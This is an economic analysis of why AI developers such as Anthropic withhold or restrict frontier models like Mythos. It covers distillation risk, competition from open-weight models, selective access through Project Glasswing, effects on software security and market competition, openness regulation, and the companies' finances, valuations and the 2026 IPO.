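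A developer that postpones a training run, instead of withholding a finished model, has not yet paid for the training and can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime. But if its rivals keep training, it may never have a better model than theirs to sell.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He also admits that a company at the front accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company and sometimes does not, and that its own racing leads others to race. If he is right about the racing, Anthropic shortens its own lead by pushing ahead, which makes it more expensive to hold a model back.

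### Distillation

Withholding a model can also lengthen its developer's lead, because competitors without access to the model cannot train their own on its answers. This method, called distillation, can take much less time and money than developing the same abilities independently.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. In a statement quoted by Stratechery, it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to pass as an ordinary customer. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, and its figures do not show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude.

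A high price would hardly have stopped them. If each exchange used 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, 16 million exchanges would have cost about $880,000 at the April price of Opus and $4.4 million at the price of Mythos Preview. Even the higher figure is small for a company that trains large models. Anthropic's vetting of customers is a much stronger barrier.

The protection can make a delay cost less than it first appears. In the nine-month example, suppose one competitor can distil an equally good model within six months of the public release, while others need nine months from the date the model was finished. The lead ends at whichever date comes first.

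| Delay before public release | Value of the remaining lead if nobody distils the model | Value if a competitor can distil it in six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2 months | $3.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 3 months | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 4 months | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 9 months | $0 | $0 |

With the distiller in the market, the developer can wait up to three months without losing money, because each month of delay also delays the distiller by a month. After that, each further month costs the developer $500 million, because the competitors that train their own models end its lead. Sales to vetted customers during the delay would add revenue.

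Ben Thompson of Stratechery argues that weaker open models would also help developers that are short of chips. Businesses have to rent chips to run open models, so these models compete with developers for compute as well as for customers. If the open models are worse, businesses have less use for those chips, and developers can rent them on better terms.

But OpenAI and Google have the staff and chips to train strong models without distilling Claude, and OpenAI took only five months to put Astra on sale. Competitors can also keep distilling the older models that Anthropic sells to everyone. Some approved customers, including Google and Amazon, build competing models, so Anthropic has to rely partly on its contracts with them.

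Withholding gave much less protection once Fable 5 went on general sale, because outsiders can learn from its answers on everything the filters allow. Anthropic's filters against distillation make this harder, but they must find a few suspicious accounts among a huge number of ordinary ones. Withholding now mainly protects the cybersecurity and biology abilities that Fable does not offer. A developer that kept its model entirely in-house would be better protected but could not sell access to it.

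### Cheaper models from below

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on December 1, 2026. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon presents Ergo as an American alternative to the Chinese models that lead this part of the market. One of those models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

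Amazon has invested in Anthropic but gives away Ergo, a competitor to Claude. It can still earn money when customers rent its chips to run Ergo. Thompson made a similar argument in April about Meta, which earns its money from advertising. He thought Meta should release its Muse models openly, because a free model close to the frontier would most hurt OpenAI and Anthropic by weakening their power to set prices.

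Customers already make heavy use of open-weight models. Vercel, which hosts websites and passes customers' requests to various AI models, reported in July 2026 that open-weight models had reached 29% of the volume on its platform. In August it reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had overtaken Google by volume and that the cost per token had fallen by 13.6%. Peterson cites Vercel data showing that OpenAI's token volume on the platform nearly doubled between June and July, while the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15%. Customers were therefore choosing cheaper OpenAI tokens, and the average price must have fallen by roughly 40%. Open models need not have caused this, because OpenAI put two cheaper models of its own on general sale in July.

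Peterson cites work by Demirer and co-authors (2025), who found that customers respond quickly to prices when several companies host the same open-source model. This is limited evidence of how readily customers switch suppliers, because changing hosts is the easiest kind of switch. The model stays the same, so the customer has nothing to rewrite or test again. A bank that moves from Claude to Kimi has to check whether the new model handles its instructions, tools and documents as well as the old one did.

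Open weights also cost money to use, because the customer needs chips and engineers to run the model or has to pay a host. PitchBook adds that open models lack the connections to business software that keep large customers with Anthropic. Peterson points out that open models may also become scarce, because a company that gets close to the frontier may prefer to sell its model.

### Which work a cheaper model can do

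The scores for Ergo and Opus 5.5 help show when a cheaper model is good enough. Suppose Opus costs $10 per task and Ergo costs $1. Out of 100 tasks, Opus would complete 85 for $1,000 and Ergo would complete 65 for $100. The customer would pay $900 more for 20 extra successes, or $45 each, so Opus is worth the money only if a failure costs the customer more than $45.

If the customer can cheaply tell which attempts have failed, it can give all 100 tasks to Ergo for $100 and then pass the 35 failures to Opus for $350. It gets at least as many successes as with Opus alone, for $450 instead of $1,000. Anthropic's income from this customer falls by 65%, even though the customer still needs Opus. This works well for code with automatic tests, or for extracting invoice figures that a program can check against the totals.

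The stronger model has a bigger advantage on long jobs. If a job has five steps that must all succeed, and the models complete each step as often as they passed Amazon's test, Opus would finish 44% of jobs and Ergo 12%. Using a cheaper model also saves less money when errors are hard to notice, as in a legal argument or the design of an experiment, because an expert has to check every result.

In security work, how easily another model can replace Mythos depends on how well hidden the flaws are. In June, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify, so a company with neglected code may not need Mythos for a first scan. An open model also comes without the application, data retention and resale rules that apply to Mythos. Mythos is much harder to replace for the work that alarmed security experts in April. Platformer reported that it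 might find five separate vulnerabilities in one piece of software and chain them into a new kind of attack. A bank that wants to know whether someone could do this to its payment system gains little from a cheaper model that finds the five flaws but not how to combine them.

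## What changes for customers and the rest of the industry

In the spring of 2026, many companies without Mythos Preview had competitors that were using it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use the model to search their security products for flaws before most smaller security firms could, and Cisco could use it on network equipment that competes with Huawei's. A developer's choice of customers can therefore affect competition in markets where it sells nothing.

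### How selective supply affects competition

Suppose two security firms each have 500 customers who pay $10,000 a year, and only one firm gets the restricted model. If that firm's product improves enough to attract 100 of the other firm's customers, it gains $1 million in annual revenue and the excluded firm loses the same amount, even though the excluded firm's product is no worse than before.

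A developer may profit from such a shift if it also has a product in the market. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that supplies AI to other businesses and competes with them for the same users. If the company gives those businesses a weaker model, some of their users switch to its own product. But it loses API income when the businesses close or find another supplier.

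Anthropic has this conflict in coding tools, because Claude Code competes with products such as Cursor and Replit that use its API. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic earns $20 a month from each of an outside tool's 100 users and $100 from each Claude Code user, and that it withholds its best model from the outside tool. If 10 users switch to Claude Code, Anthropic gains 10 × ($100 − $20) = $800 a month. If the tool's maker also moves 30 other users' work to OpenAI, Anthropic loses $600 of that, for a net gain of $200. If the maker moves 50 users' work instead, Anthropic loses $1,000, for a net loss of $200. Anthropic therefore has less reason to favor its own product when toolmakers can easily change suppliers.

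For restricted models, Besanson adds a measure of how far the public version lags behind:

capability gap = (restricted model's score − public model's score) ÷ restricted model's score

In his model, the gain from shutting out competitors grows with this gap and with the share of paying customers who cannot buy the restricted model. He put the gap between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's public model at 25% to 40% in cybersecurity. A US government test of how well models write working exploits supports that range. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, a gap of 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, so the gap was 29% for a customer who could also buy from OpenAI.

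Besanson assumes a single dominant supplier and identical competitors, and he chose several of the values in his economic model by judgement. He concludes that the advantage lasts for as long as the developer withholds the model. That conclusion is too strong for the present market, where within five months OpenAI began selling a model that raised comparable concerns.

Besanson proposes testing whether a developer favours its own products by sending identical requests through its app and its API and comparing speed, errors and features. For a restricted model, a regulator could also check whether partners, after getting access, win customers from excluded competitors. As of April, he had found no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code preferential treatment.

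### Share prices and complaints

Security companies' shares moved sharply on news about Anthropic's models, but not always in the direction that early access alone would explain.

| Date in 2026 | News or period | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Zscaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 23 | Second trading day affected by Anthropic's new code scanner | Down nearly 10% | Down 3% | Down nearly 10% |
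| March 27 | Leak of Mythos | Down 5% | Down 5% | Down 6% |
| April 7 | Launch of Project Glasswing | Up 6.2% | Up nearly 5% | Not given |
| May 1 to 21 | Rally in security shares | Up 46% | Up 38% | Up 33% |

*Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (B2B News, 2026) reported the February falls in cybersecurity stocks, and *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported those in March. Both times, investors seem to have feared that AI would replace security products or make attacks worse. The April gains are the best sign that investors valued early access, because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto were both named as partners on the day their shares rose. It was CrowdStrike's best day in over six months, according to *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge* (Malik, 2026).

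The May figures, from Webull, suggest a broader cause. Fortinet gained 54%, more than either partner, although Anthropic had not named it as a launch partner. Investors may have decided that more capable attackers would increase demand for every kind of protection. But Fortinet could also have been one of the 40 or so unnamed organisations with access, which makes the comparison less clear. In any case, share prices reflect expected profits, and Joseph Gallo, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, warned that the benefits of AI would take years to arrive, according to *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*.

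No public record has emerged of an excluded vendor losing a contract because of Glasswing, or of a formal competition complaint about the programme. Civil society groups did ask the US Federal Trade Commission in August to investigate AI companies' practices, but their concern was the destruction of books that Anthropic had scanned, according to MLex's *AI industry book destruction merits US FTC antitrust probe* (2026).

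Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that Glasswing could break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. Members share technical information with one another, and Google could secure its browser before competitors had the same chance. However, Anthropic chose the members, so a claim that they had jointly shut out their competitors would need evidence that they had a part in that choice.

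### Measured effects on software security

Mosk's study provides the most direct measurements so far. He compared 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models, over the six months before and after April 2026. Published flaws in the Glasswing companies' software rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies, or 36 more per company each month on a base of 29. A rise is usually good news, because companies tend to publish a flaw together with its fix.

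The Chinese companies differ from the Glasswing companies in size, disclosure rules and access to other AI models, so Mosk also compared the Glasswing companies with 26 large companies from elsewhere. This comparison showed an increase of only about 40%, with weaker statistical evidence. The lower figure may be a better estimate of what Mythos added to the tools that Western companies could already buy. But it covers only April and May, before Anthropic expanded the programme, and some of the 26 companies may have had access to Mythos without saying so.

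The effect on attacks is less certain. The share of Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month started at 1.4% and fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies. In the comparison with the 26 other companies, the share exploited within three months fell by a similar proportion, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share can fall just because a company publishes more flaws. If a company goes from publishing 1,000 flaws to publishing 2,200, and attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.6% even though attackers exploit as many flaws as before. Still, the results are evidence against the fear that publishing more flaws would give attackers more to exploit.

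Independent researchers had to compete with the model. Many of them earn bounties, which software companies pay for each valid report of a flaw. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than before and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month. Excluded companies therefore got some help from researchers displaced by Mythos. The researchers' income may still have fallen if those companies pay smaller bounties.

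Open-source teams without the model kept up with the fixes that reached them. Debian, Ubuntu and other Linux distributors still took a median of one day to pass on fixes for flaws in Glasswing companies' software. But Mosk could count only published flaws, so his figures exclude maintainers' backlog of reports.

### Countries left out and admitted later

European institutions waited longer for access than American and British ones. In mid-April, Anthropic planned to give UK financial institutions access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). A month later, the European Commission still had no access after four or five meetings with the company (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). European banks were among the most worried, because many run ageing software and the largest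 US banks already had the model.

Anthropic may not have been free to widen access, since Schaefer reports that the White House opposed this on security grounds. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, offered another explanation. He said the UK's AI Security Institute had a record of testing models well, while it was unclear how well the EU's AI Office could do this. Members of the European Parliament concluded that Europe should not depend on decisions made elsewhere to protect its own systems.

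Excluding a customer can give a competitor a valuable introduction to that customer. In May, while the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic, OpenAI offered a cyber model to European authorities and businesses. On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Glasswing. MLex reported in September that ENISA had been granted Mythos 5. By then the agency already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a later cyber model than the one offered in May.

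Chinese and Russian companies remain excluded from using Mythos. On the exploit test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, less than half Mythos Preview's score. The exclusion also harms people elsewhere, since someone in Europe with a Lenovo laptop or a TP-Link router depends on security work by a company that cannot use Mythos.

So far, there are only forecasts of the long-term effect on small businesses in countries that have access. In Firooz's (2026) model, wider use of AI lets small companies take market share from large ones. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds opportunities for smaller companies but also advantages for those with stronger existing capabilities. If Firooz is right, access requirements that only large companies can meet would delay the gains to small ones. Anthropic's decision in October to accept applications from individuals and smaller organisations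 reduces that risk for cybersecurity work.

### Software companies that depend on a supplier

Anthropic may withhold its best model from a software company that builds on Claude, and it may also launch a competing product. Security shares fell in February after a launch of this kind. Both risks are present in code scanning, where Anthropic sells Claude Security and also limits which outside products may use Mythos. The limits have a plausible safety purpose, but they also protect Anthropic's product from some competition.

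Besanson describes a strategy of "open early, closed late", in which a supplier offers good terms until other companies have built their products around its model. The supplier can then worsen the terms by almost as much as it would cost those companies to leave. If a software company would have to spend $1 million to rewrite and retest its product for another model, it will accept nearly $1 million of extra costs before it switches.

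Following Nadella's advice to build AI systems around a company's own data would keep that cost low. In the essay quoted by Stratechery, he describes a "learning loop" that includes the company's knowledge base, its records of how staff work and its private tests of whether a model gets better at tasks that matter to the business. The loop would preserve what he calls the "company veteran" expertise when the company changes models. Nadella compares the alternative to the outsourcing that hollowed out industrial regions, and warns that it would be politically unacceptable for a few models to take all the value. Thompson replied that the outsourcing had happened anyway.

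Microsoft has an interest in this advice, since its software business would suffer if customers worked directly in Claude or ChatGPT. It has partly followed the advice by offering Claude alongside OpenAI's models in its Copilot assistant.

The evidence on how readily customers switch models is mixed. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found frequent turnover among the leading models on two platforms, and that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Many customers still pay for closed models, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) takes as a sign of substantial switching costs. Some may instead be paying for reliability or for a supplier they can hold responsible.

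Nadella's approach protects a company better against price rises than against withheld models. A security firm that can change models in an afternoon still cannot use Mythos without Anthropic's approval, so the ability to switch helps only if another developer sells something as good.

### Lost use and prevented harm

Restricted sale prevents some valuable work, but it may also protect people who neither buy nor sell the model. Suppose general sale would give users benefits worth $800 million a month after the cost of running the model, and sale to vetted customers only would give them $200 million. Restriction would then cost users $600 million a month. Suppose general sale also creates a 2% chance each month of an attack that does $50 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $1 billion a month.

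If restriction prevents 70% of the expected damage, it saves $700 million, and society is $100 million better off each month. If it prevents half, society is $100 million worse off. The developer's accounts would not show which outcome occurred, because most of the damage falls on other people.

A safeguarded version makes restricting the full model much easier to justify. If it restores $550 million of the lost monthly benefits without enabling more attacks, the remaining restriction costs users $50 million a month and needs to prevent only 5% of the expected damage to be worthwhile. Withholding Mythos therefore probably reduced welfare most in the nine weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. Since then, the loss has fallen mainly on people who need the blocked cybersecurity and biology abilities.

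The share of harm that restriction prevents depends on whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which concerns open-weight models, notes that a state agency or organised criminal group may be able to steal a model, distil it or use a foreign equivalent. Restriction may then delay honest users more than the most dangerous attackers. The paper recommends estimating how long each group would take to find an adequate substitute and how much new capability a release would give that group.

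Unauthorized people may be able to use a model even when its developer limits access to a few customers. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Far more people could have used it under general sale.

### Usage fees and access fees

Price can also exclude customers. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a small country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. Businesses in one sector can adopt the AI to replace their unskilled workers, who must then find jobs in the other sector. New businesses can enter freely, and neither sector exports. The monopolist charges a usage fee for each unit of output and may also charge each business a one-time access fee that doesn't depend on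 how much it produces.

A usage fee raises the cost of every unit, so consumers pay more. An access fee reduces the number of businesses that can survive:

number of businesses = total margin over unit costs ÷ (other fixed costs + access fee)

If customers' spending leaves $30 million to cover fixed costs, and each business has fixed costs of $100,000, the market supports 300 businesses. Charging each business another $100,000 for access cuts that to 150, which leaves consumers with less variety. This example holds national income constant, but in the full model income also falls because the fees go abroad.

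The monopolist's fees are limited because businesses can keep their old methods. Suppose a product costs $10 to make without AI and $2 in wages with it. With no access fee, businesses will accept a usage fee of up to $8. At $8, the AI saves them nothing, so they have no savings to pass on to consumers. If the monopolist adds an access fee, it must lower the usage fee. Athey and Scott Morton call the set of highest acceptable fee combinations the adoption frontier. They find that a monopolist typically charges both fees and sets them on this frontier, so if a regulator caps only one, the other will rise.

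In this model, displaced workers can lose wages when cheap AI arrives and lose again when the monopolist raises its price, because goods become more expensive and the workers' old jobs do not return. The result depends on the supplier being foreign and on how well the other sector can absorb the workers. By contrast, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) conclude that an AI company that cares mainly about stable employment should charge more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, while one that values overall welfare alongside profit should charge closer to cost.

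Athey and Scott Morton's model helps explain the compliance costs of vetted access. Like an access fee, these costs are largely the same whether a customer buys a million tokens or a trillion, so they deter a small laboratory more than a large drug company. The model leaves out misuse, so it cannot show whether the checks are worth their cost. It also doesn't describe Anthropic's present market well, since competition with OpenAI has helped push prices down.

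### Rules that require openness

A government could instead press developers to open their models. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game between a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model to a particular field. The regulator sets a minimum level of openness and a penalty for falling short. The two companies negotiate how to divide the revenue, the developer chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

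Openness runs from 0, where the developer releases nothing, to 1, where anyone can use and modify every component. The specialist's cost of making a given improvement is inversely proportional to openness. The table applies the paper's formula for the specialist's best choice, assuming the developer's negotiated share is 50% and running costs are 10% of revenue.

| Openness | Cost of a given improvement | Improvement the specialist chooses |
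|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 times | 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.175 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 0.027 |

When the original model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both companies, because the specialist's improvements create more revenue to share. When the model is strong, the developer can earn a lot by keeping it closed, and a rule may move some income to the specialist at the developer's expense. If the penalty is too small to change the developer's decision, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, which leaves both companies worse off and the model no more open. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the developer may withdraw the model.

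A frontier developer with a valuable model is therefore the hardest to influence with a modest fine. But Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness is generally beneficial and leave out safety risks. They also include only one developer and one specialist, so their analysis cannot show how a competitor's release would change the decision. It helps explain what specialists lose when a developer closes a model, but not whether Anthropic should have opened Mythos.

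### Favouring defenders and concentrating power

The argument for giving defenders early access is that their work also protects people who don't have it. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital without access to Mythos is safer once it installs the update. A few large software makers can protect many people this way, while each additional customer creates another chance of theft or misuse. Mosk's results support part of this argument, since companies with access found more serious flaws and did not take longer to fix those that outside researchers reported.

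Concentrated access also has drawbacks that a count of flaws leaves out. Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, told Schaefer that selective distribution creates a "bottleneck" that can weaken Europe's control over its own technology. A company or country that depends on one developer's approval negotiates price, data terms or political conditions from a weak position. OpenAI's George Osborne said that AI developers "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety", though he was promoting a competing offer at the time.

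In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) accept restrictions on the most capable models but want public bodies to set the conditions of access. Companies with products to sell would then no longer choose who can use those models. Public control would not necessarily prevent political favouritism, as the US government's unpublished rules in 2026 illustrate. Toh and Jain would keep weaker models open so that people can run them privately, adapt them to neglected languages and examine them independently.

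Besanson would let the developer restrict access on safety grounds if it publishes its reasons, admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need and sets out the conditions for wider release. He judged that Anthropic met these requirements in April, partly because it had included competitors such as Google and Microsoft. That judgement seems generous, since European banks and small security firms had much the same need and had to wait. Singh suggests that the companies ask the US Department of Justice to review such a programme in advance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department expedited these reviews for medical suppliers that wanted to work together.

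## Whether the new revenue can carry the costs and valuations

A developer that restricts a model to protect people outside the company gives up some income, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has much profit to spare. Both expect to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, and only enormous future sales could justify their valuations.

### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic had $16.956 billion in revenue and about $17.5 billion in operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026, for an operating loss of $567 million. In the second quarter, it had made an operating profit of $974 million. Revenue rose by 47% between the two quarters, but expenses rose by 66%.

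Rijo quotes two main reasons from the amended prospectus of November 2. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%, mostly because of the short-term compute, according to Nolan. This margin is a better guide to the underlying business than the swing from profit to loss. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for convertible notes that had risen in value.

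In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart (2026) argues that AI companies need so much capital that they should go public while running big losses. He attributes Anthropic's second-quarter profit to revenue outgrowing spending, and jokes that the profit was a mistake because the company had meant to grow faster. Anthropic paid a high price for extra chips in the third quarter.

Anthropic can easily afford a loss of this size. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow in the first half of the year was a positive $3.9 billion. In the same six months it earned $1.1 billion in interest, more than its operating loss. In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, Kedrosky (2026) therefore calls the company "a bank with a money-losing AI side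 gig", and warns that the interest will disappear as Anthropic spends the cash.

### Payments that do not depend on sales

Anthropic's long-term contracts limit its choices much more than one quarter's loss does. By early November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Rijo describes the total as spending over the next two decades. Equal payments over 20 years would be about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, though the real schedule is probably uneven.

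Anthropic must pay most of this money whether or not it uses the chips. Peterson cites a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, which listed at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade. About 80% of that amount, or roughly $41 billion a year, either could not be canceled or was owed regardless of usage. The share may differ for the newer total of $895.4 billion.

| Cost | What happens if the developer withholds a model |
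|---|---|
| Multi-year compute contracts and leases | Mostly due in full, even if the chips are idle |
| Short-term compute | Due until the contract ends; the developer can then let it lapse |
| Training of the withheld model | Already spent |
| Researchers and other staff | Unchanged unless the developer cuts jobs |
| Payments to sales partners | Fall with sales |

Payments to partners include the fees Anthropic pays to cloud marketplaces and the share of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total. Savings on these payments would offset little of a large drop in sales. If Anthropic had lost a tenth of its third-quarter revenue, or $1.7 billion, and had saved only the marketplace fees on that revenue, at about 8%, its operating loss would have grown from about $0.6 billion to $2.1 billion.

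That example assumes the chips had no other paying work. In the spring of 2026, customers of Anthropic's older models could use those chips, but the new contracts are meant to end the shortage of compute. Nolan reports that Anthropic is building dedicated infrastructure, Anthropic Direct, to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. If that capacity arrives faster than demand for the older models grows, a chip that does not run the withheld model will earn nothing unless researchers can use it. Anthropic will then have a stronger financial reason to release its next model than it had in April.

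Long contracts add to the risk, because Anthropic has promised to pay suppliers for years while many of its large customers can leave at any time. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, and Kedrosky regards this revenue as directly exposed to falling token prices. Peterson says the company must fill the capacity it has committed to at prices that cover the cost, and still pay for new models.

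### OpenAI's projected deficit

OpenAI expects to use far more cash. Peterson cites a *Financial Times* report on a private presentation in which the company projected a free-cash-flow deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Free cash flow is the money left from revenue after operating costs, taxes, capital spending and day-to-day funding needs. The deficit averages $55.6 billion a year, so the $122 billion that investors committed to OpenAI in March would cover a little over two years.

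The same report gave forecasts for OpenAI of $856 billion in compute spending and $350 billion in revenue in 2030. The compute forecast is close to Anthropic's $895.4 billion, but Anthropic's figure is a total of signed contracts, which cover a longer period.

OpenAI therefore depends more on new investment than Anthropic does. In the autumn it was seeking another $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg reports that Peterson cites. If OpenAI delayed a major model and its revenue arrived late, it would have to buy less compute or raise more money from investors with weaker sales.

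### Working backwards from the valuation

Analysts usually forecast a company's sales and then estimate what the company is worth. Peterson reverses the calculation. He starts with the price investors paid in the spring of 2026 and works out how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify it:

λP = Σ [R₀ × (R_T ÷ R₀)^(t÷T) × m_t ÷ (1 + r)^t] + q × R_T × m_T × (1 + g) ÷ [(r − g) × (1 + r)^T]

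The Σ adds up the years from t = 1 to t = T. The cash margin changes by the same amount each year:

m_t = m₀ + (m_T − m₀) × t ÷ T

| Term | Meaning | Value in Peterson's reference case |
|---|---|---|
| P | Price of the whole company after its funding round | OpenAI $852 billion; Anthropic $965 billion |
| λ | Share of that price that the company's operations must justify | 1 |
| R₀ | Annual sales pace at the start | OpenAI $24 billion; Anthropic $47 billion |
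| R_T | Annual revenue in the final year | The unknown |
| T, t | Number of years in the forecast; a particular year | T = 10 |
| m₀, m_t, m_T | Free cash flow as a share of revenue at the start, in year t and in the final year | From −10% to 25% |
| r | Discount rate, the annual return investors require | 15% |
| g | Annual growth after year ten | 2% |
| q | Share of the value after year ten that Peterson counts | 1 |

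The part before the plus sign is today's value of the cash the company generates in the first ten years, and the part after it is today's value of all later cash. For Anthropic, the formula gives revenue of $1.469 trillion in year ten. At a 25% margin, that is $367 billion of free cash flow. If that amount then grows by 2% a year, the later cash is worth about $2.88 trillion in year ten and $712 billion today. About 74% of the valuation therefore comes from cash generated after 2036.

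| Case | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: 15% discount rate, 25% margin | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| 10% discount rate, 40% margin | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| Cash arrives later | $1,440 billion | $1,634 billion |
| Half the value after year ten | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion |

In the reference case, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 49% a year for a decade and Anthropic's by 41%. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, growth of 31% and 23% a year would be enough. But investors would have to accept a lower return, and the companies would have to keep 40 cents in cash from each dollar of sales after paying for research and new capacity. Peterson does not predict which case is right, and the range is too wide to show that the valuations are wrong.

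If customers worldwide spend $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, OpenAI and Anthropic would together have to collect 56% of it in the reference case, or 15% in the easier case. If customers spend only $2 trillion, the reference case is impossible, because it requires the two companies to collect about $2.8 trillion.

Subscriptions would supply a small part of this revenue. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring OpenAI $52.8 billion a year. In February, OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers and 9 million paying business users. API sales would have to supply nearly all the rest, at least $295 billion a year, unless advertising or other income grew very large.

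The $400 million a year from vetted customers in the earlier example is about 0.1% of what Anthropic needs even in the easier case. Services and royalties could add more, but a developer would still need to sell strong models to a very large number of customers to justify these valuations.

### What a long delay could cost

One of Peterson's cases gives a rough idea of what lengthy withholding could cost, though he did not study withheld models. In this case, cash margins stay negative for five years, reach zero in the sixth and still rise to 25% by the tenth. In his reference case, they turn positive in the third year. The delay raises the revenue OpenAI needs in year ten by about 9%, or $119 billion, and the revenue Anthropic needs by about 11%, or $165 billion.

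This comparison could overstate the cost. In Peterson's calculation, the whole company's margins change for most of a decade, whereas Anthropic withheld one model from the public for nine weeks and kept selling the others. A simpler calculation suits a short delay better. If all of Anthropic's future cash arrived nine weeks late, its value today would fall by 2.4% at a 15% discount rate, or about $23 billion at the May valuation. The true cost in the spring was surely much smaller, because most of Anthropic's sales did not depend on Mythos Preview.

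This estimate could also understate the cost of delay. In Peterson's delayed case, revenue keeps growing and the company is as profitable in year ten as it would have been without the delay. But a developer that withheld its best models for years might permanently lose customers to rivals. That would mainly reduce the value of the period after year ten, which makes up about three quarters of the valuation. If the lost customers halved that value, the required revenue would rise by about 63%, compared with 9% or 11% if the cash only arrived late.

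OpenAI's projections are already worse than the delayed case. When Peterson replaces the first five years of his calculation with the $278 billion deficit, spread evenly, the revenue OpenAI needs in year ten rises by 24% to $1.632 trillion. Any further delay would raise it again.

### The share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under the terms Anthropic (2026) announced on November 10, the company was to sell 97% of the shares and existing holders the rest. Its cash and available credit should therefore have risen to roughly $225 billion, about a quarter of its commitments.

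Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong, but weaker than some investors had hoped earlier in the autumn. Anthropic first set an IPO price range of $70 to $78 a share during a sell-off in AI stocks. That range valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion some people had suggested weeks before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). The final price was $83. The shares first traded at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed that day at $97.17 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*).

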